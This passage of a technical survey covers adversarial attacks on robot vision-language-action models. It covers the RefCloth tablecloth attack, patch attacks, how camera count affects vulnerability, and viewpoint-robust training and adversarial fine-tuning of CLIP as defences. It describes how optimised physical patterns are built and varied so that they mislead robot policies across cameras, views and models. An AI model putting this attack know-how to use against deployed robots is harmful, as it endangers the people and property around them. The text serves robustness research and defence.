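The schedule's advantage over even sampling was 5.6 points for the closest starting positions and 9.2 points for the second most distant group, even though fine detail is visible at close range. The attack was also weakest when the robot started close, at 61.6%, and strongest when it started far away, at 97.4%. A robot that starts farther away needs more movements to reach its goal, which gives the attack more chances to mislead it and makes it hard to tell how well the texture itself works at each distance.

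### One tablecloth seen by two cameras

Liu and colleagues' RefCloth attack puts the perturbation on a 60 by 40 cm tablecloth. The main camera views the cloth from a fixed position, while the wrist camera views a changing part of it from above. In LIBERO's Object suite, the cloth lies on the floor, where the objects stand.

They optimised one pattern on OpenVLA-OFT, using images from both cameras at 296 moments in four tasks from the Spatial suite. The loss measured how far the pattern shifted the model's internal features from those for a plain cloth. They then tested the pattern unchanged on π0 and π0.5 in all 40 tasks.

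The table shows average success rates, with 100 trials per suite for the plain and optimised cloths. The random patterns had the same average and maximum colour change as the optimised one, and nearly the same coarseness.

| Tablecloth | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 94.0% |
| Plain | 75.8% | 92.8% |
| Random pattern, average of three | 56.0% | 86.4% |
| Optimised pattern | 13.3% | 49.0% |

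The controls account for part of the drop in success, especially for π0. Of the 76.5 points π0 lost, a plain cloth accounts for 14 and a random pattern for nearly 20 more. Optimisation added about 43 points to the loss on π0 and 37 on π0.5. In the Long suite, a plain cloth on the table was enough to cut π0's success from 79% to 43%.

During training, Liu and colleagues randomly moved, turned and mirrored the pattern on the cloth, using the same change for both cameras. Each camera therefore saw many parts of the pattern at many angles, which is much of what happens when a camera moves over a patterned surface. The camera positions themselves came from the recorded tasks, so the training added no new ones. The table gives the net drop in success, in percentage points, compared with a plain cloth.

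| Tasks used in training | Model tested | Pattern kept in place | Pattern moved and turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | π0 | 26.8 | 66.3 |
| One | π0.5 | 12.8 | 44.3 |
| Four | π0 | 36.0 | 62.5 |
| Four | π0.5 | 12.3 | 43.8 |

With four training tasks, varying the pattern's geometry added 26.5 points on π0 and 31.5 on π0.5. Once the geometry varied, adding three more tasks made little difference. This is the strongest evidence from VLAs that varied training conditions help a perturbation work in new situations, though it supports varying the geometry rather than adding more kinds of scene. Part of the benefit may come from the varied patterns being coarser, since those optimised without variation were more fragmented.

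New tasks bring new camera paths, but the attack's success on them is a poor measure of transfer to new views. In the Spatial suite, the net drop for π0 was 70 points on the six tasks not used in training. The average over all ten was 77, which implies about 88 on the four training tasks. For OpenVLA-OFT, the model used for the optimisation, the drop was larger on the new tasks (52 points) than on the training tasks (23 points). The tasks evidently differ in how easy they are to disrupt, and this can outweigh any effect of whether a view was seen in training.

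The nearly orthogonal gradients mentioned earlier came from these two cameras. The gradients had similar lengths and a median cosine similarity of only 0.005 to 0.054, so optimising for the main camera alone would probably neither help nor hinder the attack much through the wrist camera, at least at first. If two gradients have equal length and are at right angles, a step along their average makes 71% as much progress for each camera as a step of the same length computed for that camera alone.

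The camera that matters more can change during a task. In a test of eight moments on OpenVLA-OFT, the wrist image accounted for 85% of the change in the robot's action at step 10 and 40% at step 50.

The cloth's large size explains part of its success. Liu and colleagues optimised the same tablecloth with each of two patch attacks. EDPA, from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, changes the encoder's features and their relation to the instruction. UPA-RFAS, from *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), is designed to transfer between models. The table shows success rates, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

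| Attack | π0, flat patches | π0, tablecloth | π0.5, flat patches | π0.5, tablecloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 72.5% | 56.0% | 86.5% | 86.4% |
| UPA-RFAS | 63.3% | 25.3% | 83.5% | 64.3% |
| EDPA | 49.3% | 14.3% | 68.3% | 57.0% |
| RefCloth | not tested | 13.3% | not tested | 49.0% |

On π0, switching from patches to a cloth had a much larger effect than changing the loss. But the cloth covered 12% to 24% of the main image and 23% to 41% of the wrist image, while the UPA-RFAS patch covered only about 4% of each. A fair test of whether attachment to a surface helps would compare a patch and a cloth that cover similar shares of the image.

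Lu and colleagues describe their patch as transferring across viewpoints. During training, they vary the patch's position, rotation and skew, but these changes keep its area constant. The training therefore omits the shrinking caused by tilt and distance, which was a major reason the flat surface became less effective in Lee and colleagues' test.

The optimised cloth works better on some models than on others. On X-VLA, which uses a different image encoder, it lowered average success in LIBERO only from 97.7% to 91.4%. X-VLA was much more vulnerable to a cloth optimised on it, which lowered success to 20.8%. Results also vary between optimisation runs. Four runs that differed only in their random seed produced net drops of 32.0 to 45.5 points on π0.5. Lee and colleagues, who do not report repeated runs, found an advantage half the size of that spread for training from far to near.

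All the RefCloth results come from simulation. Liu and colleagues leave tests of printed cloths, with folds and real lighting, to future work. Folds could be a serious obstacle, since they change the angle and visibility of each part of the pattern separately.

### Whether a second camera protects

A second camera could make a robot safer by giving it a view that the perturbation does not affect. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* suggests that additional views may help, because EDPA did less harm to models with two cameras. EDPA pastes its patches into the camera images instead of placing them in the scene. It uses a separate patch for each camera because it has no way to calculate where one physical patch would appear in both images. The table shows failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

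| Model | Cameras | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch | EDPA minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1 | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100.0% | 53.3 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 50.5 points |
| π0 | 2 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% | 26.7 points |

Under attack, OpenVLA fails much more often than either two-camera model, but it also fails more often without an attack, and nearly half the time with a random patch. After subtracting the effect of a random patch, the attack increases failures by almost the same amount for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA's failure rate reached 100%, so the attack's effect on it may be larger than the table shows.

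The paper acknowledges that the models differ in more than their cameras. Another explanation it offers is that OpenVLA's encoder relies too much on how robot arms look, because its training images came mainly from cameras that always had the arm in view. The patches often look somewhat like robot arms. π0 learned from wrist images from the beginning, while OpenVLA-OFT added them later, which would explain why π0 resisted the patches best. If this is right, the protection comes from more varied training data, and a second camera helps only because it supplies that data.

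RefCloth tested the cameras more directly. Liu and colleagues used π0.5 on the Object suite throughout and controlled which camera's image contained the optimised pattern, with a plain cloth in the other camera's image. They ran 100 matched trials for each condition.

| Image with the optimised pattern | Success rate | Net drop |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98% | |
| Main camera only | 88% | 10 points |
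| Wrist camera only | 75% | 23 points |
| Both | 34% | 64 points |

The plain image does seem to protect the robot, which usually finished the task when only one camera's image contained the pattern. If the two images caused failures independently, success with the pattern in both should have been about 67%, but it was 34%. Of the trials that failed with the pattern in both images, 38 had succeeded with it in either one alone. The model apparently uses one camera to make up for the other, which it can't do when the pattern is in both images.

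A real cloth on a table would normally be visible to both cameras, so the last row is the realistic one. The single-camera rows are more like a sticker on a lens or a small pattern that only one camera can see. The result comes from one model and one suite, and the pattern had been optimised for both cameras together. It doesn't show that moving cameras are more vulnerable than fixed ones, because size alone could explain the difference between the first two drops. In this suite, the cloth filled about 12% of the main image and 34% of the wrist image, where its colours were also more visible.

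Other tests give little reason to rely on additional cameras. Lee and colleagues tested a texture optimised for one wrist camera against a policy with a stereo pair. The robot went to the adversarial object in 63% of trials instead of 79%, but it still missed its real goal in 79% instead of 81%. The two stereo views may have been too similar for the second camera to help much.

The tablecloth pattern also worked against a two-armed robot with three cameras, controlled by X-VLA in another simulator. In a task with a hammer, the success rate was 75% without a tablecloth, 57% with a plain one, 42% with a random pattern and 2% with the optimised pattern. The drop with the plain cloth suggests that the model was unused to tablecloths.

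Compared with random noise on the same object, adversarial textures in Dai and colleagues' tests lowered success by an average of 41 points on π0.5, which uses two cameras, and 24 points on OpenVLA, which uses one. Textures made for OpenVLA had almost no effect on π0.5, whose success rate stayed between 92% and 97%. Textures made for both of π0.5's cameras lowered OpenVLA's success to between 26% and 61%. This would fit the idea that a perturbation has to be trained for every camera, but OpenVLA is also sensitive to any unfamiliar texture. On one of the bowls, random noise alone cut its success from 77% to 53%.

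An additional camera probably protects a robot against patterns which that camera cannot see, and much less against a surface in full view of every camera. No one seems to have published a test that trains the same VLA on the same tasks with one camera and with two, then attacks each version with patterns optimised for its own cameras. Until someone does, an evaluator should test a robot with the pattern visible to all its cameras at once, because testing one camera at a time would have missed most of the failures in the RefCloth experiment.

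## Training the model to withstand changes of view

A defender may want a model to answer correctly when it sees an ordinary object from an unusual angle, such as a chair photographed from below. The defender may also want correct answers when the chair carries an adversarial pattern that the camera sees from many positions. Researchers have worked on unusual views for years and report clear gains. They have barely tested protection against patterns seen from many positions, and better accuracy on ordinary objects is not evidence that a model resists these patterns.

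### Searching for bad viewpoints

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, looked for camera positions from which a classifier misjudges an unaltered object. Their method has four steps:

1. Take 100 pictures of the object and train a neural radiance field on them. This is a small network that stores the colour and density of each point in space and can draw the object from new positions.
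2. Describe a viewpoint by six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position, and start with a bell-shaped distribution over them.
3. Draw 50 viewpoints from the distribution, render the object from each and record the classifier's loss.
4. Shift the distribution towards the viewpoints with the highest losses, and repeat steps 3 and 4 about 100 times.

The search needs only the loss values. Tracing gradients back through the renderer would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of memory for one picture of 400 by 400 pixels. With $J_v$ as the loss from viewpoint $v$, the method maximises

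$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\,[J_v] + \lambda H(p)$$

where $p$ is the distribution and $H(p)$ its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. Without the entropy term, the distribution would shrink towards a single viewpoint, and nobody can hold a real camera in exactly one place.

On 100 synthetic objects, the classifier ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of pictures from random viewpoints and 89% of those from viewpoints in the distributions that ViewFool found. For a vision transformer, the figures were 48% and 82%. Dong and colleagues also filmed eight real objects from near the worst viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified at least 81% of the frames of seven objects and none of the frames of the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

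They then collected 10,000 renders from viewpoints where ResNet-50 did badly into a benchmark, ImageNet-V. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested scored 70% to 80% on natural views, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. Classifiers adversarially trained against pixel noise also did badly, an early sign that resistance to noise is separate from resistance to viewpoint changes.

### Training on the bad viewpoints

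A year later, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, turned the search into a training method, VIAT. For a classifier with parameters $\theta$ and training objects $i$, it solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{p_i} \Big(\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\,[J_{v,i}(\theta)] + \lambda H(p_i)\Big)$$

The inner step finds viewpoints of each object that cause errors, and the outer step trains the classifier on pictures from those viewpoints, mixed with ordinary photographs. A classifier can fail from several directions, such as from behind and from directly above, so VIAT represents the viewpoints with 15 bell curves, where ViewFool used one. To save time, VIAT updates the viewpoints of only one object per class in each round of training. Half the time, it also uses the viewpoints of another object in the same class, because similar objects,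 such as two sofas, tend to cause errors from similar angles.

The table shows accuracy from bad viewpoints on objects that were not used in training.

| Training pictures | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| With common views added | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| With random views added | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| With bad views added (VIAT) | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs changed by at most about 0.3 points. Training on random views alone produced about half of VIAT's gain on ResNet-50 and 70% of it on the transformer. The gains were much smaller outside these renders. VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.5 to 5.5 points on real videos of five kinds of object, and by 1.5 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that includes unusual viewpoints.

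### Aligning the views of an object in CLIP

Training ResNet-50 with VIAT on 1,000 objects takes about 400 hours on a GPU, according to Ruan and colleagues, who developed Omniview-Tuning (2024) to train CLIP and similar models with less compute. Omniview-Tuning uses a fixed collection of 4.6 million image-text pairs instead of searching for new viewpoints. The images show roughly 100,000 objects, some rendered and some filmed. An existing VLM wrote the captions, and the prompt identified each object because this VLM also misnamed objects seen from odd angles.

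Omniview-Tuning keeps CLIP's usual objective of matching pictures to texts and adds one that pulls together the embeddings of different views of the same object. In each round, it computes the embeddings of all views and a weighted average of them for each object, called the anchor. It then picks the five views farthest from the anchor and trains the image encoder to move them closer. The added objective doesn't constrain the other views, which helps preserve the model's existing abilities. Training adjusts only 6.6 million added parameters in a model of 151 million.

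The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on four benchmarks of unusual views. OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP are openly available versions of CLIP.

| Benchmark | OpenCLIP, small | OpenCLIP, large | MetaCLIP, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ | +22.4 | +16.6 | +9.0 |
| ImageNet-V | +7.5 | +6.5 | +2.0 |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses | +5.9 | +4.9 | −1.9 |
| MIRO | +2.4 | +7.7 | −1.7 |

The largest gains, on ImageNet-V+, are probably inflated. This benchmark of 100,000 renders from the VIAT project seems to show the same 1,000 synthetic objects as IM3D, which supplied training pictures for Omniview-Tuning. On the other three benchmarks, OpenCLIP gained between 2 and 8 points. The large MetaCLIP, which started out strongest, lost a little accuracy on two of them.

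The training also weakened other abilities, mainly in small models. The small OpenCLIP lost about 11 points on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, and about as much on paintings and other artistic renderings. The large OpenCLIP lost 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.2 on the artistic renderings.

Most of the benefit came from aligning the views. On the large OpenCLIP, training on the new pictures and captions alone raised average accuracy on unusual views by 2.6 points, while the full method raised it by 8.9. Choosing the most distant views mattered less. In a test on the small model, doing so scored only 1.1 points higher than choosing views at random.

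### Worst-case poses for models that answer in words

*AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the search for bad views to generative VLMs and made it work from a single photograph. The program cuts out the object, estimates its 3D shape, and turns, shifts or resizes it. An image generator then blends the object back into the background. The program searches for changes that make the picture match the correct text less well. A separate model scores how natural each picture looks, so that the search doesn't succeed merely by distorting the object.

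A small OpenCLIP model was right on 98.0% of 300 photographs. Random changes of pose and size lowered this to 62.6%, and the worst changes AdvDreamer found lowered it to 18.0%. A model with 17 times as many parameters scored only 18.7% on the worst changes. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 75.4% to 56.3% with random changes and to 50.3%, only 6 points lower, with the worst ones. AdvDreamer had searched for the worst changes using a different model, OpenAI's CLIP.

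Part of the drop may come from the image processing. The main comparison includes no images that went through the same steps without a change of pose, so it cannot separate the effect of the new pose from that of flaws in the reconstruction. In a physical test, Ruan and colleagues placed 12 real objects in the poses that the search had found and filmed them. OpenCLIP recognised all the objects in their natural poses, none in the generated images, and the correct object in 51.3% of the video frames. Real changes of pose are clearly harmful, but in this test they were only about half as harmful as the generated images suggested.

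The project also produced MM3DTBench, a set of 215 difficult pictures with questions. Most of the 13 VLMs tested on it scored below 50%. The 13 included GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

### Robots whose camera has moved

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested VLAs after moving the main camera up to twice as far away, shifting it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turning it by 2 to 10 degrees. They left the wrist camera in place. The drop to below 30% mentioned earlier occurred in only some models.

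| Model | Usual camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% |

A wrist camera clearly helped OpenVLA-OFT, but π0 has one too and still did badly.

More varied training data can largely solve the problem. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with changes to cameras, lighting, objects and other conditions. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. They made the training and test scenes with the same software, so the model had already trained on the kinds of changes used in the test.

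Results on LIBERO-Plus from 2026 are mostly better than those of the original models, but still uneven:

- *E0.5* (2026), which describes a robot model based on 3D vision models, reports 84.4% with a moved camera, without training on the changed scenes.
- *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7% for a model that expresses movements relative to the local scene and not in fixed room coordinates.
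- *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 65.7% for a model that succeeds 96.8% of the time in the usual set-up.
- *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 60.9%, even though its model had the best overall score in its comparison.

Moving the camera therefore no longer makes every new model fail, though it remains one of the harder changes.

*AnyCamVLA* leaves the robot model unchanged and corrects the camera images it receives. A separate network takes the current images, along with the positions of the current and original cameras, and generates the images the original cameras would have shown. It produces about 27 images a second, faster than the robot model needs them. When the main camera moved by the largest amount tested, up to 15 centimetres and 60 degrees, the robot model π0.5 succeeded 45.0% of the time with neither corrected images nor extra training, 86.2% after training on additional views, and 92.5% with corrected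 images.

When π0.5 trained on new views of only one task, it got worse at the other nine tasks from new viewpoints. Training on new views also gradually weakened its performance from the original viewpoint. Redrawing avoids these problems, but it requires known camera positions and a network suited to the scene. Before further training on simulated pictures, the redrawing network lowered π0.5's average success on long tasks from 49.0% to 33.2%. Redrawing can also fail when the new camera is far from the original position or when something hides much of the scene.

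### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

None of this work put an optimised pattern on an object. Research on defending CLIP against adversarial perturbations has developed separately, mostly with image noise. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) divides the defences into three groups: fine-tuning the image encoder on perturbed pictures, adapting the text prompts, and correcting the input or output at test time. Adversarial fine-tuning solves

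$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J(\theta, x+\eta, y)\Big]$$

For each training picture $x$, the inner step computes noise $\eta$ that raises the loss, and the outer step updates the encoder so that it still gives the correct answer $y$. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), a method called TeCoA started this approach in 2023. TeCoA compares the perturbed picture with the texts for the possible classes. This can overfit to the training data, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). A later method, FARE, needs no class labels. It trains the encoder to give a perturbed picture nearly the same embedding as the original encoder gives the clean one.

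Researchers usually fine-tune the encoder on one dataset, such as ImageNet, and test it on others with newly computed noise. Some also test the encoder inside a generative VLM. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), for example, does this with LLaVA on classification, captioning and question answering. These tests vary the pictures and the tasks, but each perturbation applies to one fixed picture, so the camera never moves around a perturbed object.

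Ruan and colleagues compared such encoders with theirs on unaltered objects. The table shows how often LLaVA's captions named something close enough to the correct class.

| Image encoder in LLaVA | Photographs, usual poses | Photographs, unusual poses | Renders, ordinary views | Renders, bad views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 67.5% | 58.7% | 58.8% | 32.1% |
| TeCoA | 65.5% | 49.2% | 42.6% | 22.6% |
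| FARE | 65.2% | 50.8% | 49.2% | 23.1% |
| Omniview-Tuning | 65.9% | 59.1% | 61.8% | 41.0% |

On photographs, adversarial fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 2 points for objects in usual poses and by 8 to 10 points for objects in unusual ones. Using TeCoA or FARE to protect a robot from perturbations would therefore probably also make it worse at recognising ordinary objects from odd angles. The renders are less informative about viewpoint, because both encoders lost at least as much accuracy on ordinary views as on bad ones.

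### No test with textures and new views

No published study seems to have trained a VLM or VLA on textures optimised over several views and then tested it on such textures from held-out views. In principle, adversarial fine-tuning could do this by replacing the noise $\eta$ with a texture $\delta$ and averaging over $K$ viewpoints:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{objects}}\Big[\max_\delta\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_{v_k}(\theta, \delta)\Big]$$

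One obstacle is the amount of computation this training takes. With 10 optimisation steps and 16 views, each object must be rendered and passed through the model 160 times before the model's weights are updated once. Training against image noise with the same number of steps takes 10 passes and no rendering.

Several studies have tested related forms of training. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained robot models on worst-case scenes and report that this made them more robust. The scenes had rotated objects, changed lighting, or an everyday picture, such as a barcode, placed on the table where it would disrupt the model. None contained an optimised pattern. Rotation alone raised OpenVLA's task failure rate from 23.5% with the objects in their usual poses to 56.0% with random rotations and 83.0% with the worst-case ones.

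*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* includes a defence against optimised patches, but only those pasted into the camera image. Newer defences for robot models include *RECLAIM* (2026), which uses attention feedback to counter patches, and *CertVLA* (2026), which aims for certified protection against physical visual attacks. Hingun and colleagues trained a detector against patches on road signs, and it became very hard to fool, so this kind of training can work, at least for a detector facing flat patches.

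### Whether view invariance helps the defender

No one has directly tested whether an encoder like that of Omniview-Tuning, which treats different views of an object alike, would also be harder to fool with a texture, and there are good arguments on both sides.

Training the model on many views may help it resist adversarial perturbations. An encoder that has learned to ignore details specific to one view gives the optimiser less to exploit. The model may also become more confident from odd angles, so a weakened perturbation would be less likely to change its answer.

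The pessimistic argument is that training an encoder to withstand changes of view could also make adversarial textures work from more views. If an encoder gave every object, including a repainted one, the same embedding from all sides, a texture that fooled it from one view would fool it from every view. Such a texture would be harder to find, but the attacker would no longer need to optimise over several views. Real encoders are far from this extreme, and the alignment they have learned between views of ordinary objects may break down on adversarial ones.

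The earlier toy model helps show where the disagreement lies. In that model, $a$ is the strength of a texture change that works from every view, and $b$ is the strength of one that works from a single view. The table uses invented numbers again to show the effect of a perturbation on an ordinary encoder and three hypothetical view-invariant ones.

| Encoder | $a$ | $b$ | One training view: effect there | One training view: effect elsewhere | Very many training views |
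|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Fewer quirks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Fewer quirks, weaker shared direction | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Fewer quirks, stronger shared direction | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.80 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

Both sides can be right about the "fewer quirks" encoder. With this encoder, a perturbation made from one view does less harm from that view and more from others, because the optimiser puts more of the budget into the shared direction. An attacker who optimises over very many views does as much harm as before. The disagreement therefore depends on how training for view invariance changes $a$, which nobody seems to have measured.

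Older research on 2D images gives some reason for caution. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, in a simple classification task, resistance to small noise and resistance to rotations and shifts are nearly mutually exclusive. The task has one strong feature and many weak ones. Relying on the strong feature protects a model from noise but causes errors when that feature moves. If the model uses only the weak features, it withstands the move, but noise can overwhelm them. The trade-off may be less sharp in real networks.

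Experiments also suggest that resistance to pixel noise and resistance to spatial attacks are at least partly separate. *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) found that training on features that withstand pixel noise did not help against spatial attacks. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that networks designed to handle rotation consistently were much less vulnerable to geometric attacks. Neither result shows what happens when a camera moves around a solid object with an optimised texture.

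*AnyCamVLA* redraws the picture as the robot's original camera would have seen it. If an attacker optimised a texture for that view, moving the camera might weaken the attack, and redrawing the view might restore it. The redrawing could also wash out the pattern. In simulated tests, the redrawn pictures differed from the true ones by the equivalent of about 18 brightness levels out of 255, which is enough to lose faint detail but probably not a bold, coarse pattern.

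### An experiment that would decide it

The experiment should start with several copies of the same CLIP encoder:

- one left unchanged;
- one fine-tuned on multi-view pictures and captions, without aligning the views;
- one fine-tuned on the same data for the same time, with the views aligned;
- one adversarially fine-tuned on image noise;
- one fine-tuned with both view alignment and image noise.

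Comparing the two copies trained on the same multi-view data would isolate the effect of alignment. Testing the copy that had both kinds of training would show whether they conflict.

For each copy, the researchers would optimise new textures on the same objects, all absent from training, using 1, 4 and 16 views and the same budget. Textures made for the original encoder could fail simply because the model had changed, so reusing them would be misleading. The test views should include a whole withheld sector as well as some views between the optimised ones. Unaltered objects and matched unoptimised patterns should serve as controls.

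If alignment lowers the net effect on held-out views for textures made from 1, 4 and 16 views, view invariance protects the model. If it weakens single-view textures only from the view they were made for, while textures made from 16 views work as well as before or better, it offers no protection against an attacker who plans for a moving camera. The researchers could also measure the gradients' size and their similarity across views. Greater similarity alone would not show whether alignment protects the model, because it could come from a smaller $b$ or a larger $a$.

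Tests of an aligned encoder would need to report accuracy under attack as well as attack success rate. Suppose the original encoder recognises an unaltered object from 40 of 100 views, and an adversarial texture fools it from 20 of those, a success rate of 50%. An aligned encoder might recognise the unaltered object from 60 views, but only by a narrow margin from the 20 additional ones. If the texture fooled it from those 20 as well as the original 20, the success rate would rise to 67%, although both encoders would still be right from 20 views under attack.

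Testing 50 objects instead of five would narrow the margin of error from 22 points to about 5, if the view gap varied between objects as much as in the earlier example. A robot version of the test should follow, with the encoders inside a VLA and the texture visible to every camera, because further training on robot data could undo the alignment.
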